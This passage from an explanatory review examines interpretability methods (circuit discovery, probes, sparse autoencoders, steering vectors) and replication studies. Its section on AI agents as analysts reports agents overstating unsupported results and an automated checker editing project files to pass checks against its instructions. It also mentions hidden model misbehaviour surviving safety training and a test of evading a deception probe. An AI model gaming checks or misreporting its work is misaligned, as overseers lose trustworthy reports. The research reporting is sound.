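Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected performance. They took the connections that appeared only in the circuits for one word frequency and added them to a core that all the circuits shared. If these connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words of that frequency. But they improved accuracy on other words 81% to 97% as much as on words of that frequency. In all but the smallest model, a larger core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.

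To check that the test could find differences, they also trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks built to have them.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse are not interchangeable, because they don't succeed on the same examples. Two circuits agreed about 60.3% of the time on whether an example was right or wrong. That sounds substantial, but two circuits that are each right most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

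$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, which implies that chance would have produced about 59.7% agreement.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the circuits could barely do the task. A third of them had only ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%. If a circuit counts as right when it prefers the correct name to the other one, that is roughly chance, and the results of two circuits performing at chance will be uncorrelated whatever the model's mechanism is. Larger circuits reached 95% accuracy, and kappa stayed below 0.05 for them too. That is stronger evidence, since circuits with a shared mechanism should tend to fail on the same hard examples, but it rests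 on a small number of failures.

Makou and colleagues have a similar problem. In the four larger models, pairs of their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, which they take as evidence that the circuits work alike. But the circuits' average accuracy in those models was 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their failures were unrelated. The agreement therefore doesn't support the case for one mechanism, which depends on the shared core and the transfer tests.

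Those tests mostly varied the words in the prompt, whereas Mahale varied the analysis. Makou and colleagues tried neighbouring thresholds and a second way of finding circuits, and still found little specialisation, but they didn't test anything like Mahale's range of settings. They also acknowledge that a model might contain several independent pathways that each perform the whole task. Two such pathways would pass every transfer test and still be different mechanisms, just as the tiny XOR network contained several perfect circuits that computed the answer in different steps.

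The truth is probably in between. Low overlap alone is poor evidence that two circuits describe different mechanisms, and much of the variation in published circuits may be harmless. But nobody has shown that the disagreements in Mahale's study are harmless. A direct test would keep only the specifications whose circuits perform the task well, then check whether those circuits transfer and whether they fail on the same examples.

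Even if there is only one mechanism, the published conclusion can be wrong, because researchers usually go beyond listing connections and claim that a behaviour happens in certain layers or that a certain component is responsible. A second team that found an equally good circuit could reach a different conclusion without making a mistake.

### What this means for a menu

Designers of patching tools should worry most about circuit size. In Mahale's data, comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the flip rate from 73.2% to 27.5%, much more than fixing any of the seven settings did. Users may not realise they are choosing a size, because the menu usually offers a threshold instead.

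Browser tools for circuit tracing have this kind of setting. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) varied only the two thresholds that determine which features and links to keep in circuit graphs for short factual prompts. Across nine combinations, the average overlap was 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh paired strict thresholds for features with loose ones for links, and vice versa, so a user who moves one slider slightly will probably see a smaller change. The links that survived all nine combinations carried 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Finding them added a fifth of a second to the original calculation, so a website could easily mark them on the graph. However, they would be robust only to changes in the thresholds, not to a different prompt or metric.

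The metric had the largest effect of the seven choices in Mahale's study, and Zhang and Nanda give good reasons to prefer the logit difference to probability. The combination of ablation and corruption explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale, although the two look less important in the table. Fixing only one of them may therefore achieve little. The random seed hardly mattered, so a tool that lets users rerun an analysis with only the seed changed would give them false reassurance.

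A tool could avoid almost all of this disagreement by fixing every setting. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that finds and evaluates a circuit in four lines of code. The library offers 13 ways to find a circuit and recommends EAP-IG as the default. Seth and colleagues report that EAP-IG and closely related methods produce highly stable circuits when the data are resampled. They also had the software report six checks on each circuit, because any single score depends on the ablation method.

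EAP-IG is a reasonable default, and one version of it has the best average score on a standard benchmark. But Makou and colleagues chose not to use it for their copying task. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits got 2% to 15% of examples right, while circuits of the same size from a slower method got 88% to 96%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections to get even 49% to 60% right. Two people who both used the default on this task might well find similar circuits that do little of the copying.

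Mahale's largest circuits show even more clearly that agreement across settings can be misleading. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, whatever settings had produced them. A tool that always kept 10,000 connections would therefore look perfectly reliable on this task, but random circuits of that size also always agreed with each other.

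## Probes and steering vectors tested against random controls

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and two colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Because the standard analysis they ran did not correct for the number of voxels tested, it found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted the emotional scenes. In a scan with 50,000 voxels, about 50 will pass a threshold of p = 0.001 by chance.

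The salmon was a random control, something that should show no effect. Interpretability research needs such controls because agreement between analyses proves little by itself, as with Mahale's largest circuits.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) used an untrained language model as a control. They replaced the weights of BERT, which Google released in 2018, with random numbers. They then ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not trained on better than chance.

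Only the correlations could be flukes like the dead salmon result, since they come from testing many directions. Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, an untrained network receives the review, and its activations carry the sentiment. The probe's success on new sentences is therefore a correct result, but it doesn't show that the model had learned anything about sentiment.

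### How an untrained network supports an accurate probe

The probe works because the identity of each word survives the random layers:

1. The network assigns every token in its vocabulary a fixed vector of random numbers. "Terrible" gets the same vector each time it appears.
2. Each random layer adds more numbers to that vector, but the original remains part of the total.
3. Averaging over a sentence therefore gives roughly the average of its words' vectors, plus some noise.
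4. Training the probe means finding weights $w$ that give a negative score to the vector for "terrible" and a positive one to the vector for "wonderful".

If $e_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over a sentence of $n$ words, then

$$w \cdot \bar{h} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot e_i$$

Each word contributes its own score. If "terrible" scores −4, "boring" −2 and the other words 0, then "A terrible, boring film" averages −1.5 and the probe classifies it as negative. Random vectors with hundreds of numbers are nearly perpendicular, so adjusting the probe can change one word's score with little effect on the rest.

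The probe counts good and bad words, using the network only to tell words apart, so it could do the same with the text itself. Such a probe should fail on "not terrible", which a model that understood the sentence would get right.

### Comparing a trained network with twenty untrained ones

The usual benchmark for a probe is random guessing, which an untrained network can beat. Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter test. The researcher fits the same probe to the trained network and to $B$ untrained copies, each with different random weights, and calculates

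$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

The comparison used 20 untrained networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 4.8%. The trained network had to outperform all 20 to pass at the 5% level. If one untrained network did as well, the p-value rose to 2/21, or 9.5%.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Where it beats the untrained networks |
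|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | BERT | No layer |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a place from its name | Pythia-160m | Final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing on sentiment by a wide margin over 1,000 sentences. Most researchers would have reported this as a success, but at each layer at least one untrained network did as well. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, but accuracy on these sentences is still no evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The test doesn't rule out such a representation either.

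The untrained networks in the geography test kept the trained model's word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. Those vectors alone predicted locations better than guessing, so some of the "map" that a probe finds in a language model is already in its word vectors, although the model's final layers add to it.

Twenty untrained networks are too few to allow a correction for testing several layers. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.4%, and reaching that requires at least 239 untrained networks. This hardly matters for geography, because the trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above those of the untrained networks. Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating random networks "a very low bar".

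### Control tasks

An older check keeps the trained network but changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that predict a word's part of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the researcher assigns a random label to every distinct word, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and then relabels the whole text to match. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

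Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe gets 92% of the real labels right and 70% of the random ones, and a larger probe gets 94% and 90%. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 22 for the linear one. Most of the larger probe's accuracy could come from memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy.

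Control tasks can also give a misleading ranking of probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which got 74.48% of the random labels right, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the least prone to learning the task itself. This is probably because the activations help with the control task too, since the random labels depend only on the word and activations preserve the word.

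*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise the labels of the words in the training text and guess the most common label for any others, which may be much easier than the real task.

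Both objections are weaker when the control targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The control therefore shuffles the success labels only among activations from the same position.

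All 50 probes beat this control. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a successful patch above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The real probes outscored the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain that difference, so the claim that these activations contain information about success still stands.

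### Interpretable features in random networks

The labelled features in browser tools often come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A language model writes each label based on text where the feature is active. The label's score depends on how accurately a language model can use it to identify which of the highlighted words activated the feature.

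In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this whole procedure on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also tested copies with random weights, some of which matched the mean and variance of the trained weights. In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so no one could have told from the scores alone which network had been trained.

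Word identity again seems to be the reason. If a feature is active only on the word "dog", the label "the word dog" describes it perfectly, whether or not the network has any concept of dogs. Heap and colleagues tested this by giving the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so a word no longer had the same vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The features themselves did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, while in the random models they stayed simple at every depth. This comparison therefore still supports the claim that training produces more abstract features, though the label scores can't show it.

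Some evidence suggests that the scores work better in other settings. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues themselves found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest models. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where many concepts are rare and often have their own word.

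*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The best evidence for a feature comes from changing it and checking how the model's answer changes. Hanna and colleagues' Texas and California features passed this test. Features from a random network could not, because the network has no sensible answer to change. But most features on a public website have not been tested this way and have only a label and a score.

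### Information the model may not use

Even a probe that beats every random control shows only that information is present. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of the small model Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the model's answers.

Billa found that the logit lens was a better predictor of steering success. For each layer, he measured how often decoding the activation directly gives the right answer as the top word. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers, the highest rate in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked, depending on the model. Part of this correlation is trivial, because steering never works for concepts that the lens never detects. Among the remaining concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two small models and above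 0.8 in larger ones.

In one demonstration, Billa steered Gemma-2-2B towards "Paris" on prompts about London. When steered at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model and a common default, had no effect. A user who tried only the middle layer would have concluded that steering doesn't work on this concept.

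A failure to steer doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. The later layers may need that information in a form that adding one vector doesn't provide. Patching replaces the whole activation, so it might succeed where steering fails.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give a more detailed example of a probe direction that didn't control behaviour. People tend to take more risks after a loss while their bet is still open, and fewer once it is settled. The paper tests whether the model Gemma 3 4B represents this difference and uses it when it gambles. Walsh and Barkett averaged the difference in layer 18 activations between settled and open outcomes over 756 pairs of prompts. This direction also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts, including some written by another company's model.

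They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. They used 648 prompts at each strength and got about 480 usable answers. Pushing towards "settled" at a strength of 50 raised the average bet by 7.24 francs, and pushing the opposite way raised it by 11.80. If the direction controlled gambling, the opposite push should have lowered the bet. The median change in both bets and risk was zero at every strength.

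A plain correlation would have been misleading. Prompts one standard deviation further along the direction came with bets 84 francs higher, but the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompts, such as the topic and the amount of money.

Their result is limited because they steered at only one layer and one token position. The language models they tested without steering also did not gamble in the human pattern, so there may have been no behaviour for the direction to control. Steering did have a slight effect on a simpler question, whether the outcome was settled. The share of "settled" answers was 14.0% without steering, 19.8% with a push towards "settled" and 12.0% with a push away. The evidence still supports the claim that the information is readable, but not that it drives the model's risk-taking.

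### What a random direction does to the output

When steering changes a model's behaviour, the effect may come from the size of the added vector rather than its direction. Adding any large vector disturbs a model and may make its text shorter, blander or less coherent. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same magnitude.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied whether models carry information about upcoming events in a story before they write them. A probe could predict whether the next event would be a "social event", meaning one that changes the relationships between characters. They turned the probe's weights into a steering vector and had OLMo-3.1-32B write 100 stories under each of four conditions: steered towards social events, steered away from them, steered in one random direction, and not steered. A language model then labelled the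 events in each story.

At strength 16, the average share of social events changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Push | Compared with no steering | Compared with the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −6.58 | |
| Towards social events | +17.13 | +23.70 |
| Away from social events | −24.36 | −17.78 |

Without the random control, Jung and colleagues would have credited the vector with the whole 24-point reduction, although a random push of the same size produced about a quarter of it. For the push towards social events, the disturbance that a random push causes seems to have worked against the vector, so the comparison with no steering probably understates the vector's effect. Subtracting the random direction's effect from the vector's assumes that the two add up, which may not be exactly true. But the vector outperformed the random direction by a wide margin both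 ways, so the claim that it can shift the mix of events still holds.

Using only one random direction limits the support for the claim. By Méloux and colleagues' formula, a comparison with a single control can't give a p-value below 1/2. Jung and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but these concern whether the difference would hold up in more stories written with the same directions. Another random direction might have moved the share by 2 points, or by 15. They acknowledge that one direction is a limited control.

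The vector also wasn't specific to social events. Steering towards them reduced changes inside characters' minds by about 7 points and changes in the outside world by about 10. One event can belong to several types, so an increase in one type didn't have to reduce the others.

A probe predicted social events about as well in Gemma-4-31B as in OLMo, but steering failed in Gemma. Jung and colleagues tested both models in a trial with 30 stories per condition. At strength 8, steering Gemma away from social events reduced their share by 13.88 points, but steering towards them also reduced it, by 11.68 points, and most of the stories in both conditions had degenerated. They chose OLMo for the main experiment because steering had worked there, and the 100 random seeds they used included the 30 from the trial. They disclose both the choice and the reuse. The result is therefore good evidence about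 OLMo but weak evidence about language models in general.

Some steering vectors have passed tests against random controls. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that make Qwen3-4B decline to answer a question because it is ambiguous, harmful, or about something the model can't know. Adding these directions in the middle layers made the model decline more often, subtracting them made it decline less often, and random vectors had no effect.

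### Why a random direction is a weak control

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In $d$ dimensions, this cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.014 for the 5,120-dimensional activations of Qwen3-14B. A random steering vector therefore usually has little connection to the behaviour being tested, and beating it shows only that a vector is better than an arbitrary one.

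In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran a preregistered test comparing random directions with two stricter controls. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and measured the change in the logit difference between two answers to each of 128 questions. They adjusted the strength of every direction so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

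| Control directions (320 of each) | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 3.84 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from the same prompt pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 |

The strictest control randomizes the labels in the data used to build the steering vector. That vector is the average of many differences, each between a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic version of a prompt. Luo and colleagues flipped a coin for each pair, reversed the difference if it came up tails, and averaged again. If the labels didn't matter, the rebuilt vectors should have worked as well as the original.

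Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the real one, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 1.6%. That missed the 1% threshold set in advance. But those four closely resembled the real vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The individual differences mostly point the same way, so a rebuilt vector keeps much of the original direction when the coin flips come out uneven. A quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. This control therefore partly compares the steering vector with itself, and failing it doesn't show that the vector is meaningless.

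A second part of the test covered the questions that responded worst to steering, and the vector failed this part against all three kinds of control. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so steering pushed the answer the wrong way on at least seven questions.

English-to-French steering passed every part of a similar test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering away from toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. Luo and colleagues calculated that a small departure from the test's assumptions could overturn the passing results. Still, the French result shows that a steering vector can meet a much higher standard than beating one random direction.

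### Many vectors with the same effect

Passing a test against random controls would not show that a vector is the model's own representation of a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that very different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so one can't tell from behaviour which of them the model uses.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers and the later layers use only the first two. Adding $(1, 0, 0)$ then has exactly the same effect as adding $(1, 0, 5)$, although the angle between these vectors is about 79 degrees. More generally, for a small push the change in the output is roughly

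$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $o$ is the list of logits, and $J$ is a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each number of the activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

A researcher can therefore add any amount of $v_0$ to a steering vector without changing what the model does.

The argument is exact only for small pushes and a single prompt. The matrix $J$ changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore tested the argument on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random perpendicular directions to each steering vector and measured the trait in the model's output. The average difference from the original vector's effect was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations,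 below 0.2, the conventional cutoff for a negligible difference.

They also extracted each vector by a second method, using the main direction of variation in the activations. The two versions had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. Such small differences are convincing evidence that the two versions are equivalent only where the original vector has a large effect, because two vectors that do almost nothing will also have similar effects.

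Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

The equivalence has limits because a vector's direction still matters, even though more than one vector works. Among the vectors that Luo and colleagues rebuilt with random signs, those with a higher cosine similarity to the real vector tended to have a larger effect (rank correlation 0.94). Someone who only wants more formal text can use any vector that works, but a researcher who claims to have found "the formality direction" needs evidence besides the change in formality.

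### Why the effect varies from input to input

A steering vector can also work on average but fail on many inputs. If steering raises a score by 30 points on 60 inputs and lowers it by 20 on the other 40, the score rises by 10 points on average. Someone who tries one of these inputs at random in a browser has a 40% chance of seeing the score fall.

Braun studied this variation in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked reliably for some behaviours but had small or unpredictable effects on others. Vectors were more reliable when the differences between the paired prompts used to build them pointed in similar directions. When the differences varied widely, their average represented few of them well. Steering also worked better when the vector clearly separated activations for the two kinds of answer.

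Braun concludes that the method is too simple for some behaviours, because it adds the same vector to every input, but the model may represent the behaviour in a more complicated way. Better vectors can't fix that, but a researcher can at least check how consistent the differences are before steering.

For other behaviours, the choice of prompts may need fixing. Itai and colleagues compared two ways of building their steering vectors. One took questions the model should decline and questions it should answer from separate datasets, which also differed in style and subject. The other used pairs of questions that were identical except for one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about a novel that doesn't exist. The matched pairs consistently gave stronger steering for all three reasons to decline.

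## Attempts to rerun interpretability research

Random controls and multiverse analyses show that a method can mislead people, but not how often published conclusions are wrong. Finding that out requires repeating finished research. In 2026, several teams did this for work on model internals, some by hand and some with AI agents.

### Thirty projects and a checklist

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a research project, reruns its code and applies a list of pass-or-fail checks. They used it on 30 projects. In ten, another agent had tried to replicate a known result, such as the circuit for the task with John and Mary. In ten more, an agent had explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten consisted of human researchers' code and papers.

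The coherence checks test whether a project's conclusions fit its results and whether its code follows its plan. The reproducibility checks test whether the code runs and whether a fresh attempt gives the same numbers to within 5%. A third group tests whether the finding holds for at least one new model or example. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

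This doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false. There are 11 reproducibility checks, and a project needs to fail only one. If a project had an independent 80% chance of passing each check, its chance of failing at least one would be

$$1 - 0.8^{11} \approx 0.91$$

Some checks also have little to do with whether a finding is true. A project fails one of them if a block of its code repeats another block's calculation, and agents often failed it by copying a block to run it on new inputs. Human experts using the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on this check for only 30% to 40% of the projects. Many other failures came from missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and agents often fixed these errors a few steps later. One human project had a notebook that would not open because its file lacked a closing brace.

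Bai and colleagues also scored strictly, running each evaluation three times and counting a check as failed if any run failed it. When they required two failures out of three, agreement with the human experts rose from just over 80% to 89.4%.

The failure rates for the coherence checks are more informative. The figure in the first row below follows from the average Bai and colleagues report for all five checks.

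| Check | Projects that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The conclusions match the recorded results | 1 |
| The effects are more than negligible | 2 |
| The code carries out the whole plan | 7 |
| The project justifies its main choices and conclusions | 7 |
| The main results have error bars or a statistical test | 24 |

Since 24 projects are 80% of the total, every project that failed on coherence lacked a proper measure of uncertainty, whatever its other faults. Only one drew conclusions that didn't match its own results. That count doesn't measure false findings either, because a project can accurately record a wrong result.

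Some failures were serious. One human project, on removing concepts from a model's knowledge, reported results from probes and from tests against attacks, but its public code included neither the probes nor the tests. In another project, an agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not say so in its report, though its circuit held up.

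On average, the human projects passed 78.9% of the checks, the agents' replications 75.0% and their open-ended projects 75.7%. These averages give the same weight to a repeated block of code as to an unsupported conclusion, so they don't show that agents are nearly as reliable as people. All 20 agent projects lacked error bars or a statistical test, compared with four of the ten human projects. Only human projects failed the generalisation check, partly because researchers often write code for one type of model. This check was easy to pass, since one example was enough and MechEvalAgent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

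### AI agents as analysts

AI agents are the newest push-button tools, and unlike a browser tool, an agent may report a false result because its training data included the published study. When one agent looked for the circuit behind the task with John and Mary, the circuit it found kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong one. The agent's report still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent recalled the published result from its training data.

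Another agent looked for the circuit a model uses to recognise unanswerable questions. The project included the right control, which was to remove a random circuit. Removing the circuit the agent found did only 0.73 times as much damage, but the agent ignored this result and still presented its circuit as important.

MechEvalAgent caught both errors. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified, plus 51 they had missed. It usually evaluated an agent's project in less than half an hour and a human's in about an hour, while the experts spent 2.2 hours per project on average. In one of the 20 failures it missed, an agent had presented an effect of +0.13 as an average over a whole task, although it came from a single translation exercise. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one judge, so their verdicts are not a perfect standard.

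Automated checkers also need oversight. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to make a check pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. For the agents' projects, the same model that did the original work also did the rerun, in a new session. If that model tends to make a certain mistake, it could make it both times, and the matching results would look like a successful replication.

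Wang and colleagues selected 16 recent interpretability papers and gave each AI agent only the claim to be tested, without the paper or its code. Three human experts then scored the agents' experiments. One agent, Mechanist, scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower.

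These scores measure how well an agent carried out its test, not how often papers replicated, so a careful experiment that contradicted the paper could have scored as high as one that confirmed it. The marking may slightly favour confirmation, though, because agents had to give a plausible explanation only when their conclusions differed from the paper's. The agents also knew which result they were supposed to find.

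Different agents sometimes tested the same claim in different ways. One experiment called for a particular steering method, which Mechanist used, but Claude Code substituted the simpler method of averaging differences between paired prompts. Mechanist also chose the steering strength using separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength. Because steering often works only at some strengths, the two agents could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same claim. The quality scores don't measure how often that happened.

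Agents agree more when they have fewer decisions to make. In Bai and colleagues' study, all three runs of MechEvalAgent gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on most checks. But the checklist specified what to look for, and runs of the same model are less independent than separate research teams.

An agent can also search for a favourable result, whether or not the search is disclosed. In one of its own studies, Mechanist tried to make Evo2, a model that generates DNA, write sequences for proteins with more of a coiled structure called the alpha helix. It found a feature with a suitable label and steered with it. Across 900 sequences, the predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a randomly chosen feature gave 43.2%. The agent had tried several steering strengths and selected the one that produced the most helix without spoiling the sequences. Wang and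 colleagues disclose this, and the gain is probably real, given the sample size and the result for the random feature. But 56.6% is the best of several results, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sequences.

### Anthropic's features in an open model

In 2024, Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that these features could be used to steer it. Outsiders can't rerun that study because Claude's weights are not public. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated its main steps on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ready-made autoencoders from Neuronpedia, so it tested whether the claims generalise and was not a strict replication.

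The basic results held up. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on English words such as "espresso" and on coffee words in German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily over four groups of sentences, from those about physics to those about cappuccino. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. When Ronge and colleagues amplified the feature, the model wrote about coffee. Features for regret, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved in line with their labels.

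Other features did not match their labels. One in a later layer was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature was also active on other words containing "mor". A feature supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on the exposure setting of a camera.

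Someone who searched Neuronpedia for "coffee" could have picked either coffee feature, and a quick test on a paragraph about cafés would not have distinguished them. The error may be in the label rather than the feature. It may also be weak evidence about Anthropic's own features, because the public autoencoders had about 32,000 features per layer, while Anthropic's largest had around 34 million.

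Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test a representative sample. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical work should not have even a few faults that are this easy to find. That is a reasonable standard for a safety tool, but failing it doesn't show how many features are faulty. The successful examples are also selected, and their steering strengths range from 2 to 15. Still, easy access helped the sceptics here, because the public website let three outsiders check a company's claims.

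### A complaint without names, and what came of it

A student at the University of Chicago complained on an online forum that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. According to the student, one popular paper was mostly false, and its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation setup. The student estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, so a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

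Readers asked which papers the student meant. The student was 98% confident about the popular paper but refused to name it without a detailed explanation, which would take about ten more hours of work. One reader replied that a claim of widespread failure with no examples was indistinguishable from noise. Another offered $500 for a proper replication attempt, but half was payable only if the paper failed to replicate, which would have rewarded the replicator for finding a failure.

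The reader who objected was right that nobody can check a claim about an unnamed paper, but some experienced researchers in the discussion shared the student's impression. One agreed that many safety papers don't replicate well and gave the example of a project they had contributed to. The project found that hidden bad behaviour in a model can survive safety training, but many follow-up experiments did not reproduce the effect. Like many of the papers in this debate, that example concerns a model's behaviour rather than its internals. Another researcher distinguished misleading papers from fragile ones, whose results are sound but appear only when every detail is right. This researcher worried that a replication team would confuse the two.

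The same student was soon recruiting for a project to do the work, as *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* records. Second Look Research ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 in which people repeated AI safety experiments. At least two of its replications dealt with model internals, and both confirmed the main result.

One of them, *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, followed up a 2025 study by Lindsey at Anthropic. Lindsey had asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word's direction was more strongly present in the activations when the models were told to think about it. The fellows found the same effect in all 14 open models they tried, which ranged from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They also used a stricter baseline, the similarity between the activations and the directions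 of unrelated words.

In the Gemma models, the result depended on a correction. A few numbers in Gemma's activations are so large that they dominate any measure of similarity, which made the uncorrected results very noisy. The fellows subtracted an average activation, calculated from prompts that didn't mention any of the words, and published the results with and without this correction. A user who tried only Gemma, in a tool without the correction, might have reported that Lindsey's finding doesn't replicate. The forum discussion had warned about this confusion between fragile and misleading papers.

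The replication also made it less likely that the effect requires a model to be aware of its own thoughts, since even very small models show it. The fellows suspect that the instruction simply marks the sentence as worth more attention, but they haven't confirmed this. They also tested whether a model could use such control to evade a probe that detects deception. In two Qwen models, instructions to suppress the signal did not lower the probe's performance.

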